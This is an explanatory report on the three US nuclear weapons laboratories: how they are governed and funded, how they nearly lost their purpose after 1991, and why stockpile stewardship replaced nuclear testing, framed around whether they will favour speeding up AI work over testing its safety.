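# The US nuclear weapons laboratories' search for missions since the Cold War, and their role in AI

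## What are the weapons laboratories, and how are they paid and governed?

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the three United States laboratories that design nuclear weapons and certify that they work. The federal government owns them and hires private contractors to run them. Together they have about 35,600 permanent employees in New Mexico and California, based on staff figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025). They are among the Department of Energy's (DOE) seventeen national laboratories. The other fourteen include the science laboratories, such as Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley, whose largest sponsor is DOE's Office of Science.

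During the Cold War, the weapons laboratories mainly developed new warheads, which they proved in nuclear explosive tests. The United States carried out 1,054 such tests and has observed a moratorium on them since 1992. Since then, the laboratories have maintained the existing warheads and looked for other work in industrial research, energy, climate, homeland security, very large computers, and now artificial intelligence (AI) for science.

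### Two designers and an engineer

The Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, opened Los Alamos in 1943. *From Nuclear Weapons to Global Security*, a history of Sandia (Olmstead and Johnson, 2024), traces that laboratory to Z Division, the field-testing and engineering group that Los Alamos began moving to a base near Albuquerque in late 1945. The group became Sandia Laboratory in 1948 and separated from Los Alamos on 1 November 1949. The government added Livermore in 1952 to have a second team pursue thermonuclear weapons, in which a fission explosion ignites fusion fuel, and to give Los Alamos a competitor.

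Los Alamos and Livermore design the "physics package", the part of the weapon that produces the nuclear explosion. It consists of a primary, in which high explosive compresses a hollow plutonium core (the "pit"), and a secondary, which the primary sets off. Sandia designs nearly everything else: the arming, fuzing and firing systems, the power sources, the neutron generators, and the radiation-hardened electronics. It also fits the weapon to the missile or aircraft that carries it. Each warhead type has one lead design laboratory. Los Alamos is responsible for the B61, W76 and W88, for example, and Livermore for the W87 and the new W80-4. Sandia works on all of them. Los Alamos also makes pits, and the government wants it to make 30 a year.

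The rivalry between the two design laboratories produced early advances, which *The Los Alamos, Sandia, and Livermore Laboratories*, a Department of Energy history from the mid-1990s, describes as a game of leapfrog. Los Alamos developed boosting, now fundamental to every stockpile weapon. Livermore followed with a more robust primary, Los Alamos with the first radiation-imploded secondary, and Livermore with the approach behind all modern weapons of high yield for their weight. Victor Reis, who then headed DOE's defence programmes, commissioned the history while officials were examining the laboratories' future, so its praise should be read with some caution. Its argument about peer review is stronger. Secrecy rules out most outside reviewers of a warhead design, so the obvious substitute is a second laboratory with its own designers and computer codes, whose review matters more when there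 are no nuclear tests to settle a disagreement.

### Who owns, who runs, who pays

The Manhattan Project left behind an arrangement called "government-owned, contractor-operated". The government owns the land, buildings and equipment and decides what work the laboratory does. A management and operating contractor employs the staff and has considerable freedom over how they do that work. The University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943 and Livermore from 1952. AT&T, the telephone company, ran Sandia from 1949 and took no payment because it regarded the job as a service to the nation.

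In 1991 AT&T concluded that Sandia no longer fitted its business plan, and in 1993 DOE chose Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, to replace it. Today a subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia. A consortium of Battelle, Texas A&M and the University of California runs Los Alamos, and one that includes Bechtel and the University of California runs Livermore. The contractors now work for a fee, part of which depends on performance. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years* puts the possible value of Honeywell's extension at about $63.55 billion. Most of that would cover the cost of running Sandia and would not be company earnings. The extension runs to April 2037, and the government did not open it to other bidders. A contractor's interest in keeping its contract is separate from the laboratory's interest in keeping its work, and either can lose out without the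 other, as when Sandia carried on after AT&T left.

The contractors answer to a sponsoring federal agency, which has changed several times. The Atomic Energy Commission oversaw the laboratories until 1974, the Energy Research and Development Administration until 1977, and DOE after that. Congress then created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE that has run the weapons programme since 2000. According to the National Research Council's *Aligning the Governance Structure of the NNSA Laboratories* (2015), Congress did so because DOE was perceived to lack control over the weapons work and its secrets. NNSA has only about 2,000 federal staff in an enterprise of more than 62,000 people, including those at the production plants, so it depends heavily on what the contractors tell it. A panel appointed by Congress found in 2014 that NNSA's relationships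 with the contractors were dysfunctional, though a follow-up study in 2020 noted progress on some of the panel's complaints.

NNSA sends Congress a budget request each year. Congress authorises the programmes in one annual act and appropriates the funds in another, dividing them among four accounts. The largest, Weapons Activities, received $20.4 billion of NNSA's $25.4 billion in the fiscal 2026 appropriation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). This account pays for refurbishing and producing warheads, for the plants and other buildings, and for the research that certification relies on. NNSA then divides the work among its laboratories and plants. A laboratory may also take work from DOE's other offices, each with its own budget, and from sponsors outside DOE.

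Each sponsor's share of costs differs a good deal between laboratories. The shares below are based on figures in the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026), which breaks down each laboratory's costs by sponsor, excluding major construction.

| | Los Alamos | Livermore | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs, fiscal 2025 | $4.10 billion | $2.99 billion | $4.84 billion |
| Share from NNSA | 87% | 78% | 63% |
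| Share from other DOE offices | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| Share from sponsors outside DOE | 7% | 15% | 29% |
| Laboratory-directed research | $227 million | $177 million | $265 million |

NNSA's share includes money for work against nuclear proliferation and terrorism as well as for weapons. At Argonne, a science laboratory, NNSA funded only 9 percent of costs in the same year, while the Office of Science funded 59 percent.

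### Work for others

Work for sponsors outside DOE is called "work for others" or, officially, "strategic partnership projects". The sponsoring agency pays through DOE, and the laboratory uses its existing staff and equipment. The National Research Council dates the first such work to the 1960s, when the Defense Department asked one of the laboratories for sensors to use in the Vietnam War.

The Defense Department supplied about $1.7 billion of the $2.1 billion that outside sponsors paid the three laboratories in fiscal 2025. Its share of the outside work at Sandia was 92 percent. Los Alamos was the exception, getting well over half of its outside money from other sponsors. A laboratory can therefore reduce its dependence on NNSA without becoming noticeably more civilian.

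The National Research Council wrote that many laboratories had responded to uncertain funding by building up outside sponsors, in order to support the core capability that their weapons mission required. By that account, outside work is partly a way to keep skilled people employed between weapons jobs, though the sponsor still gets a useful product.

### The laboratory's own money

The third funding channel is laboratory-directed research and development, the share of its budget that a laboratory may spend on its own ideas. It is small compared with the other two, but matters more for the argument than its size suggests. The Atomic Energy Commission allowed something similar from the start, because it believed good scientists would not stay at a place where Washington assigned every project. DOE made the practice a formal programme in 1985 and gave it its present name in 1991.

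Each laboratory funds its laboratory-directed research and development by adding a percentage to the cost of everything it does and pooling the proceeds, so Congress does not vote a separate sum. At Sandia in fiscal 2025 the rate was 5.48 percent, so a sponsor who bought $100 of work paid about $5.50 more towards research that Sandia's own staff had proposed. The U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* provision requires the Secretary of Energy to give each weapons laboratory between 5 and 7 percent of its DOE national security funds for this purpose. The science laboratories mostly charge less, and Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley all had rates of about 3 percent or below. As a result, the three weapons laboratories account for two-thirds of the roughly $1 billion that DOE's seventeen laboratories spend this way.

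Legislators have never been entirely comfortable with the charge that funds this research. In its report on the 2004 spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee called it a "tax" and complained that laboratory directors could pool defence and civilian money at will. DOE was asking outside sponsors to acknowledge that the research benefited them and fitted the terms of their own appropriations. The committee's investigators found that only a little more than half of the sponsors could reliably say so, and that most signed anyway because they saw no real alternative. DOE does limit the laboratories' discretion over the spending by reviewing every project before it begins.

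Within those limits, how a laboratory spends this money is the best indication of what it would do if it could choose, because NNSA sets the priorities for its own programmes, and military and intelligence sponsors set them for work for others. A laboratory that made dependable AI a high priority, but had no sponsor for it, could use this money to start.

### Surety and acceleration

Weapons engineers use the word "surety" for a weapon's safety, security and control, which means preventing accidental detonation, theft and unauthorized use. The government turned to Sandia for a new safety concept after an accident in January 1966, when a B-52 bomber carrying four thermonuclear bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain. The high explosive in two of the bombs detonated when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium over the countryside. There was no nuclear explosion, but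 the government wanted better assurance that an accident would not cause one.

Sandia's engineers designed a pair of devices to keep a weapon from arming in an accident. The "strong link" isolates the detonators and firing circuits from electrical signals, and it opens only as part of deliberate arming. It is built to withstand an accident, but a fierce enough fire will eventually destroy any switch. The engineers therefore added a "weak link", a component the weapon needs in order to arm. In an accident, the weak link fails before the strong link does, so the weapon can no longer arm when the strong link gives way.

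Surety goes beyond careful engineering because designers must meet a stated limit and show that they have met it. Rules dating from 1968 limit the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation to one in a billion in normal conditions and one in a million in an accident. Nobody can confirm probabilities this low by observing real weapons, so the laboratories burned and crushed components, modelled the results, and found that they needed new designs. The Department of Energy claimed in its history that the resulting features "essentially eliminate" the danger, but conceded that many weapons then in the stockpile had been built too early to have all of them.

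When applied to AI, surety means work that produces evidence of whether a system is safe and dependable, or ways to make it so. This is slightly broader than the weapons sense, because weapons engineers usually list reliability separately. Acceleration means using AI to speed up research, design or production.

Some activities are easy to classify. Engineers who train a model to propose shapes for a component, so that they can run fewer simulations before choosing one, are doing acceleration. Surety includes attacking a language model to measure how often it gives away weapon-design secrets.

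Validating an AI model for use in weapon design is both surety work and design work. Suppose that designers want to replace part of a slow physics simulation with a neural network trained on earlier runs. Before relying on it, they need to know where and by how much its predictions differ from the simulation and from experiments. Validation produces evidence about an AI system, but its purpose is faster design. Counting all such work as surety would overstate the laboratories' surety efforts, since they would have to check any new design tool. The case for counting it is stronger where a bad result can keep the model out of use, or where people outside the project can use the method.

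Budget labels often do not show what the work is for. Defense Daily's *NNSA Explores Pilot Project With AWS For Genesis, Fed Spending Site Says* describes a contract worth up to $30.7 million, called the "AWS Genesis Demonstrator", for high-performance computing support and data processing from Amazon Web Services. The name is similar to that of the Genesis Mission, the DOE-led AI-for-science programme that President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. Weapons Activities pays for the contract, but computing support of this kind could be used to speed up a design or to test a model.

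### Diversification before 1991

The laboratories were taking on work outside their founding purpose well before the Cold War ended. Sandia had been building satellite sensors to detect nuclear explosions since the 1960s, in support of arms control treaties. As nuclear power spread, the government asked the laboratories to study how reliable reactors were and how severe accidents would unfold. The oil embargo of the early 1970s then led to energy research on a larger scale. By 1975 Sandia was managing part of the national programme on solar cells, and it later operated a solar thermal test facility and set up a combustion research centre.

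In the 1980s the laboratories took up missile defence, which was much closer to their original work on nuclear weapons than solar panels were. President Reagan announced the effort that became the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, and Livermore pursued one of its most ambitious ideas, an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion.

The weapons mission was secure in those decades, so fear of losing it cannot explain all of this work. National problems brought funding, and the laboratories had people and equipment that could be used on them. The official accounts mostly describe the laboratories as responding to requests, as institutions tend to describe their own past, and leave open how hard the laboratories lobbied for the work.

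AI is the latest field in which the weapons laboratories have found a mission. They could use AI to speed up their work, test whether AI systems can be trusted, or do both. Will the need to secure budgets and survive as institutions lead them to put speeding up their work ahead of testing?

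## How close did the laboratories come to losing their purpose after 1991?

Survival incentives can explain what the laboratories do with AI only if their survival was at some point in doubt. The most likely time was the early 1990s, when within about three years the government stopped building warheads, lost the adversary it had built them for, and stopped testing. The laboratories lost much of the work that had defined them but kept nearly all of their money. Nobody in government came close to shutting all three, though Livermore's place in the weapons programme was in real doubt until 1995.

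### What ended, and when

Production stopped first, partly because safety and environmental problems had halted work at some of the main plants, including Rocky Flats in Colorado, which made plutonium pits. The country had not manufactured a nuclear weapon since 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Learning to Live Without the Bomb* (December 1994). The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and the government cancelled the production it had planned for the next few years. Officials expected two arms reduction treaties, START I and START II, to bring the arsenal down to around 5,000 weapons by 2003.

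The last US nuclear test took place on 23 September 1992. That autumn Congress passed the Hatfield amendment, which limited testing and was meant to end it after fiscal 1996. The weapons programme still expected a few more tests before then. *Redefining the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Program and the DOE Nuclear Weapons Complex* (Immele and Goldstone, 1993) set out the view from Los Alamos, which hoped to use the remaining tests to prove back-up designs that could cope with the uncertainties of a test ban. President Clinton extended the testing moratorium instead, and the tests never happened.

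By 1993 the laboratories were designing no new weapons, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* noted. The office, which advised Congress on technology, was studying what else the laboratories' people and equipment might do.

### Less weapons work, almost as much money

Immele and Goldstone estimate that weapons research, development and testing fell by about 38 percent between 1987 and 1992–93. The rate of nuclear testing more than halved over the same period, before Congress acted. The decline looks steeper because 1987 was near the peak of the Reagan administration's military build-up, but it clearly began before the Cold War ended.

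Weapons research was also losing staff. Between 1983 and 1991, the number of full-time-equivalent staff directly supporting it fell by roughly a quarter at each laboratory, from about 1,700 to 1,280 at Los Alamos and from about 1,580 to 1,150 at Livermore. Its share of the laboratory's budget fell from 45 to 30 percent at Los Alamos and from 40 to 29 percent at Livermore. Rezendes (1992) gave these figures in *Issues Surrounding Consolidating Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratories*, his testimony to a House committee the day after the last US nuclear test. He directed energy studies at the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

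The Office of Technology Assessment found, however, that the three laboratories' combined operating funds grew by 58 percent after inflation between 1979 and 1992 and fell only slightly in 1993. The table adds later figures from GAO's *National Laboratories Need Clearer Missions and Better Management* (1995) and from *Fixing the National Laboratory System*, a 1997 article in Issues in Science and Technology with the Department of Energy's reply to its critics. The budgets in the table are not adjusted for inflation.

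| | Los Alamos | Livermore | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, fiscal 1992 | $1.01 billion | $1.02 billion | $1.28 billion |
| Budget, fiscal 1994 | $1.08 billion | $0.97 billion | $1.30 billion |
| Budget, fiscal 1998 (planned) | $1.15 billion | $1.08 billion | $1.31 billion |
| Staff, 1991 (Sandia: 1993) | about 7,600 | about 7,900 | 8,450 |
| Staff, fiscal 1994 | 7,024 | 7,321 | 8,494 |

These sources did not all count the same things. The 1992 figures, for example, cover only operating budgets, so differences of a few percent mean little. After inflation, Los Alamos's budget stayed roughly the same over the six years, while Livermore and Sandia lost perhaps a tenth of their purchasing power. Los Alamos and Livermore also lost about 7 or 8 percent of their staff in the early 1990s.

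The totals held up because other work replaced weapons design, much of it paid for from the same account. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed the growth partly to steep increases for cleaning up contamination from decades of weapons production, with smaller sums for non-proliferation, retiring old warheads and keeping the rest safe. Congress funded all of these as nuclear weapons activities, so spending under that heading rose in 1992 and 1993 even as design work was disappearing.

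### What the staff feared

The healthy totals were little comfort to the weapons designers. Tom Thomson, who had helped create 25 nuclear weapons at Livermore, told the Los Angeles Times that he did not know what he would be doing in a year and could hardly describe his career on a résumé. Another physicist, George Craig, had worked on weapons at Livermore for twenty years. He was trying to get into biomedicine after the laboratory told him to find a project outside nuclear weapons or leave. The head of Livermore's Human Genome Center said he had been inundated by weapons staff who wanted to join him.

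Some of this fear was justified. Livermore had already lost about 800 weapons scientists and engineers by May 1994, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported, and the laboratories still faced possible layoffs after a round of early retirements. In 1992 Rezendes had counted about 40 experienced designers of nuclear components at each design laboratory. Two years later the head of Livermore's defence systems group thought that fewer than 20 might be left at Livermore. The two counts may have used different definitions of "experienced", but a loss near that scale would be serious because people learned the skill largely by designing and testing bombs. A laboratory could lose its ability to assess warheads even if it kept its budget and hired environmental engineers.

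### What outside reviewers concluded

From July 1992 to December 1994, GAO examined DOE's nine large multiprogramme laboratories and found that they lacked clearly defined missions. Its staff interviewed the managers of three research programmes at each laboratory, held focus groups with laboratory and DOE managers, and consulted a panel of experts that included a former director of Los Alamos. One manager complained that the mission statements all looked much the same, and another said, "we don't really have a mission".

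GAO put most of the blame on DOE, which managed the laboratories programme by programme. Programme managers in Washington placed work wherever they found the right skills, and had little reason to consider the purpose of the laboratory as a whole. Non-proliferation suffered particularly, because it needed weapons designers who worked under a different assistant secretary. Reviews in 1983, 1992 and 1993 had also called for clearer missions but produced no agreement on what they should be, so the end of the Cold War alone can hardly explain the confusion. GAO listed a single laboratory for all nuclear weapons research among the ideas under debate, but neither analysed nor endorsed it. Its panel expected national security work to continue but to shift from designing weapons towards overseeing and dismantling them.

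Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary commissioned the more consequential review in February 1994, from a task force of 23 members chaired by Robert Galvin, the former chief executive of Motorola. The members included company executives, professors, a retired Air Force general, the chairman of the Union of Concerned Scientists and the president of a New Mexico physicians' group. Most had no long association with DOE or its laboratories. They studied the system for ten months, using background papers from DOE. Their report, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories*, appeared on 1 February 1995. It offered the judgement of informed outsiders but no detailed costing of the alternatives.

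The Galvin task force thought that the laboratories greatly overestimated how broad a role they could play. It found their intense search for new missions "ironic" when important work remained in national security, energy, the environment and the basic science behind them. The laboratories could apply their skills to new problems, but the task force doubted that such projects would grow into missions of their own. It was particularly dismissive of the laboratories' hope of supplying technology to industry at large, which they were then trying to do through joint research contracts. It also judged the whole system too big for its assignments, partly because of excess capacity in weapons design.

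Livermore supported only four of the eleven weapon designs then in the stockpile. The task force advised moving Livermore's nuclear materials work to Los Alamos over five years and its direct support of stockpile weapons to the other two laboratories. Livermore would keep enough design expertise to work on non-proliferation and intelligence, and to review the other laboratories' work for several years while the government developed another form of peer review. The task force did not think peer review alone justified keeping two design laboratories.

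The task force's plan called for Livermore to give up much of its weapons work, but stockpile support would be transferred only as the demands of stewardship, the military's plans and the status of test bans allowed. The task force also backed the project most likely to keep Livermore in weapons work, the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for fusion experiments. It admitted that building the laser at Livermore would strengthen weapons design there. O'Leary had already approved a proposal to build it there in October 1994.

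The task force's boldest proposal was to have one or more non-profit corporations run the laboratories under trustees appointed by the president, because it had concluded that government ownership and operation did not work well. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *Galvin Task Force Issues Report on DOE National Laboratories* (1995) records a prediction that this would make the laboratories 20 to 50 percent more effective. The task force's members disagreed about whether the arrangement would suit the weapons laboratories. Butler Derrick, a former congressman on O'Leary's advisory board, told them they were dreaming if they thought Congress would hand over $6 billion and let the laboratories do as they liked. Congress never agreed to the change, and the government still owns the laboratories and contractors still run them.

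### Should Livermore have closed?

Proposals to end Livermore's nuclear weapons work predated the Galvin report. George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, proposed in early 1992 to turn Livermore into a civilian technology laboratory. O'Leary later spoke of a possible "green lab" in California. Mello (1996), in *Livermore National Laboratory*, made the fullest case for the change on behalf of the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation in New Mexico.

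The nuclear explosive accounts for only about 5 percent of a weapon's parts, and Mello maintained that it was the most reliable portion. He argued that once a design had passed its tests, the safest way to maintain it was to make replacement parts exactly as before and keep a small group of experts who understood it. In his view, this required no new computers or experimental machines, which might even lead the laboratories to make design changes that nobody could test. He concluded that the country needed far fewer weapons physicists and certainly did not need two laboratories full of them.

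Mello thought Livermore was the easy choice if one laboratory had to go. Only two of the eight to ten weapon types due to stay in the arsenal were Livermore designs. The laboratory sat on a cramped site near growing suburbs and an active earthquake fault, and it had nothing like Los Alamos's plutonium facilities. He wanted Los Alamos to take over its weapons work in three to four years and Lawrence Berkeley to run what remained. He estimated that this and other cuts across the weapons complex would save about $2 billion a year. Mello also doubted that Livermore could simply convert to civilian research, since its managers would resist and its habits of secrecy would hinder the change. He preferred to shrink it first and let the remaining staff compete for new work.

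Other critics disagreed about where the cuts should fall. *An Alternative To The Galvin Report*, which Weida (1995) wrote with the economist Ann Markusen for about thirty peace, religious and environmental groups, proposed reducing weapons work equally at all three laboratories, because concentrating it at one would burden a single region without its consent. About a third of the existing budgets would cover dismantling weapons, monitoring the rest and preventing proliferation. Another third could go to energy and environmental research, and the laboratories could compete for the remainder, which would be open to other uses. The Los Alamos Study Group is listed as a supporter of the report, yet a year later Mello recommended sending Livermore's weapons work to Los Alamos. The critics wanted less weapons research but had not agreed on a plan that Congress could adopt.

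Official proposals were also milder than closure. Mello cites a 1994 Congressional Budget Office study as support for considering closure. According to Weida, the study's most drastic option would have ended bomb design at Livermore and expanded the laboratory's non-proliferation work. It would have cut Livermore's budget by 20 percent, saving $1.2 billion over five years.

### The case for two design laboratories

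Defenders of the existing arrangement argued mainly that the weapons work needed peer review. Immele and Goldstone added that nobody could test nuclear weapons often enough to gather reliability statistics.

Rezendes gave examples of what the competition had produced. Both laboratories were trying to make a weapon less likely to scatter plutonium in an accident. Los Alamos replaced the plutonium in one component with uranium, while Livermore kept the plutonium but separated it from the high explosive. The laboratories also borrowed from each other. Los Alamos was developing Livermore's fire-resistant component further, and Livermore's warhead for the Peacekeeper missile used a major component of a Los Alamos design. Two teams with different habits can find different solutions, which is a better reason to keep both laboratories than duplication alone.

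Mello countered that serious design errors had got through anyway, and that reviewers who depended on the same budget had reason to protect each other's programmes. Both objections have some force, but the errors are little guide to how many more a single laboratory would have missed. Even Immele and Goldstone left room for "some appropriate mechanism" other than two laboratories, which is close to what the Galvin task force said.

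Saving money was a weaker reason to consolidate the laboratories than it first appeared. In 1991 the laboratories estimated that sharing selected plutonium, tritium, explosives and testing work would save $50 million to $100 million a year within three to five years. This estimate covered only partial consolidation, and the laboratories had an obvious interest in a low figure. But Rezendes noted that nobody had yet worked out the cost of moving and rebuilding facilities or decontaminating the old ones.

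### Why Clinton kept all three

President Clinton settled the matter in September 1995 by announcing that all three weapons laboratories would stay open. A month earlier, he had committed the United States to seeking a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. The end of testing had threatened to leave the laboratories without a purpose, but Clinton said the country would need them to ensure that the stockpile was safe and reliable without tests. This work, called stockpile stewardship, became their mission.

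Politics probably mattered as well. The Senate would have to approve a test ban treaty, and senators would want to hear from the laboratory directors that the arsenal could do without tests. That gave the directors some bargaining power. Mello described DOE as a captive of its laboratories, quoting a Los Alamos weapons manager who told a newspaper, "We have to scare the politicians into doing the right thing." One remark, relayed by an opponent, is weak evidence for why the decision was made. A simpler explanation for most of it is that the president had a treaty to secure, the savings from closing Livermore's weapons work were uncertain, and the possible loss of expertise would be hard to reverse.

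In 1995 and 1996, members of Congress were still introducing bills to set up a laboratory closure commission, to cut laboratory staff by a third or more, and to abolish DOE and give its laboratories to other agencies. None became law, and by 1997 DOE was planning a budget of more than a billion dollars for each of the three weapons laboratories.

Los Alamos officials gave the strongest reason to think the danger was greater than the budgets suggest. They told GAO in 1992 that a 25 percent cut in the total weapons research budget would make two design laboratories unsustainable. This research had already shrunk by more than that since 1987, so another such cut was plausible. The officials had a budget to defend, but the loss of designers at Livermore makes their warning credible. The second design team and the careers of perhaps a few thousand specialists were at risk, but the three institutions,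 with their thousands of other staff and many sponsors, were much safer.

The threat of cuts could push a laboratory both to take on new work and to defend its old work more fiercely. The laboratories asked for a larger role in waste management and in designing new weapons plants because, Rezendes reported, such work would help maintain the existing laboratories as weapons research declined. Immele and Goldstone wrote that keeping two design laboratories on less research money would require substantial support from environmental and other work. At Livermore, according to Mello, the threat of cuts had historically made managers argue harder for the nuclear mission.

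## Why did stockpile stewardship succeed as a replacement for nuclear testing?

Under stockpile stewardship, engineers inspect ageing weapons, physicists study parts of the explosion in experiments without nuclear yield, and computer models connect the results to records of old nuclear tests. Since the mid-1990s the directors of the three weapons laboratories have reported every year on whether they need a nuclear test.

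Stockpile stewardship lasted because it answered enough technical questions for the laboratory directors to keep signing their reports, and because a president who wanted a test ban needed their signatures. Nobody has proved that it can do everything testing did.

### How stewardship works

Victor Reis, the DOE official whose office proposed the programme, explained how it works in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997), the record of a hearing on the test ban. He compared surveillance, the first step, to an annual physical. Each year the armed forces send back samples of every weapon type, and engineers take them apart and test the pieces for defects. If a defect could affect safety or performance, the plants make a new part. They also replace some parts on a schedule, regardless of condition. Tritium, for example, a radioactive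 form of hydrogen that every modern weapon needs, decays at about 5 percent a year.

As director of Los Alamos, Browne (1999) told the Senate in *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship* that every weapon type showed at least one problem a year that might need attention. Some problems dated from manufacture and others came from ageing. The plastic that binds the high explosive slowly migrates, much as it does in a car's dashboard, and the explosive can crack. Plutonium worried him more, because nobody knew whether old pits would fail gradually or all within a short time.

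Since engineers cannot set off a whole weapon, they divide the explosion into stages and study each one separately. They fly real weapons with dummy nuclear parts to check the electrical signals that start the explosion. They study the implosion by packing high explosive around a mock pit that contains no plutonium, then x-raying the pit as it collapses. Los Alamos built a machine called DARHT that can take these x-rays from two directions. Physicists also shock real plutonium with explosives under the Nevada desert, in "subcritical" experiments that never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. They cannot recreate the later stages. Browne said that no existing or planned laboratory machine could reproduce the pressures and temperatures of a nuclear explosion, so designers had to extrapolate a long way from small experiments.

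A computer simulation then puts the stages back together. According to Reis, the simulation has to predict the result of every experiment and agree with data from past nuclear tests. This required far more powerful computers than the laboratories had, partly because the weapons were ageing. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defence and of energy, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that designers could model a sound weapon in two dimensions because it is symmetrical, but that weapons decay unevenly and so need a three-dimensional model.

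The old test data are valuable but incomplete. Browne admitted that the tests had never measured some important processes, because the instruments did not exist or the schedule was too tight. The tests are also a limited guide to old weapons. Schlesinger quoted a 1978 report to Congress that attributed reliability to constant turnover of the stockpile, as newly tested designs replaced old weapons before they deteriorated. The laboratories had seldom needed tests to show that a thirty-year-old weapon would work. Under stewardship they had to show this with weaker tools, though it was a harder problem than the ones they had usually used tests to solve.

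Sandia lost less than the two design laboratories when nuclear testing ended because its components do not produce the nuclear explosion. In *Statement of C. Paul Robinson* (1999), Sandia's director told senators that engineers could simulate most normal conditions without a nuclear test. They had mainly used nuclear tests to see whether components would survive the radiation and shock of other nuclear explosions. For the W88 warhead, Sandia had put hardware through six such tests underground but more than 1,000 radiation tests above ground.

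### Margins and uncertainties

Laboratory directors have to judge from inspection and simulation results whether a weapon will work. In the early 2000s the laboratories adopted a method for this called "quantification of margins and uncertainties". The margin is the gap between what a part should deliver and the least the weapon needs from it. The uncertainty is how far off those two estimates could be. Designers want the margin to be comfortably larger than the uncertainty.

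Suppose a secondary needs at least 6 units of energy from the primary to ignite, and the best estimate of the primary's output is 10 units. The margin is 4 units. If the estimate of the output could be off by 1.5 units and the estimate of the need by 0.5, the uncertainty in the worst case is their sum, 2 units. The margin is twice the uncertainty.

In simulations, the primary's output after some decades is 9 units. Nobody has tested a primary with plutonium that old, so the possible error in this estimate has grown to 2.5 units. The table shows how the ratio changes and what the laboratory could do about it. The numbers are invented because the real ones are secret.

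| | Output | Needed | Margin | Uncertainty | Margin ÷ uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When new | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| After ageing | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Aged, with fresher tritium | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Aged, with better data on old plutonium | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

The aged weapon would probably still work, but its designers can no longer show that it would in the worst case their uncertainties allow. They can increase the margin, for example by replacing the tritium more often, or run experiments to reduce the uncertainty. Both would help, but only the experiments require new machines and more physicists.

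The method depends on a realistic estimate of the uncertainty, which is the hardest number to get. Physicists can measure the scatter in an experiment, but they have to judge how wrong a simulation might be under conditions that no experiment reaches, and they cannot quantify an effect they have not thought of. In 1999 Browne said that the laboratories' methods for estimating these uncertainties were "not yet mature", although the directors had been certifying the stockpile for several years by then.

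### The yearly assessment

President Clinton ordered the yearly certification in August 1995, and Congress later wrote an annual assessment into law. Tarter (1999), then Livermore's director, described the laboratory's part in the process in *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban*. His staff gathered all the available physics, engineering, chemistry and materials data on each weapon type, and scientists and managers across the programme reviewed it. Each of the three laboratory directors then wrote a letter with his conclusions. The head of Strategic Command, which would use the weapons in a war, wrote a separate letter after former weapon designers and officers had reviewed the stockpile for him part by part. The secretaries of defence and energy drew on this advice in reporting to the president.

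Robinson explained that the purpose of the report at Sandia was to establish whether staff had found any problem that would take a nuclear test to resolve or fix. For the first four years, they found none. The report could therefore be favourable even if the weapons had defects, as long as none required a test.

It was less clear what would make the answer yes. Laboratory and DOE officials spoke to staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs before its 1997 hearing, and one asked, "How do we know that we have failed?" and admitted that there was no acceptable answer yet. Two years later Browne still had no definite "tripwire" that would lead him to recommend a test.

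The letters gave the directors considerable influence, because if one of them refused to certify an important weapon, the president would face pressure to resume testing. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Stewards of the Apocalypse* (2016) described this as close to "blackmail power". But a refusal would also have been awkward for the director, because it would suggest that the laboratory's largest programme was failing. It was safer for a director who wanted more money to certify the weapons and warn about the future, which is roughly what all three did in 1999.

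### What the White House and the laboratories wanted

The laboratories were working on a substitute for testing before anyone offered them a bargain. Robert Barker, a former weapon designer who was then assistant to Livermore's director, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that Congress had used the fiscal 1988 defence authorisation to ask DOE for a way to depend less on tests. The resulting plan was to check new methods against tests while testing continued. In October 1992, when the law restricting tests took effect, Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, returned from Washington and told his designers to start planning for a future without testing. Reis dated the stewardship programme itself from July 1993, when Clinton extended the moratorium.

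By August 1995 Clinton needed the directors' support for his test ban. According to Robinson, who gave the fullest account, the directors told the White House they would take on the job but could not guarantee success. Officials asked, "What would it take to get you on-board?" and then offered one provision after another to address the directors' concerns.

These provisions became the six safeguards in *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards*, a State Department fact sheet from International Information Programs. The government would run a stewardship programme with a broad range of continuing experiments, maintain modern laboratories with research that could attract and keep scientists, and stay able to resume testing. It would also keep improving its treaty monitoring and its intelligence on foreign weapons. Under the last safeguard, if the secretaries of defence and energy reported that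 they could no longer certify a critical weapon type with high confidence, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty and test.

Robinson called this last promise "the most important concession by far". The directors had kept insisting that a problem might appear before stewardship was ready for it, and the White House agreed to their condition, "somewhat to our dismay". Their dismay may mean the directors had half expected a refusal, which would have given them grounds to oppose the ban. But Barker pointed out that the promise did not oblige anyone to test, and he asked senators to consider whether the process would ever lead to a test.

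Such an exchange had a precedent. According to the Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff first proposed safeguards in 1963 to win over sceptics of an earlier treaty, which banned all but underground tests. That experience taught the laboratories to distrust promises. Robinson recalled that funding for test readiness fell by about half each year once the treaty was in force.

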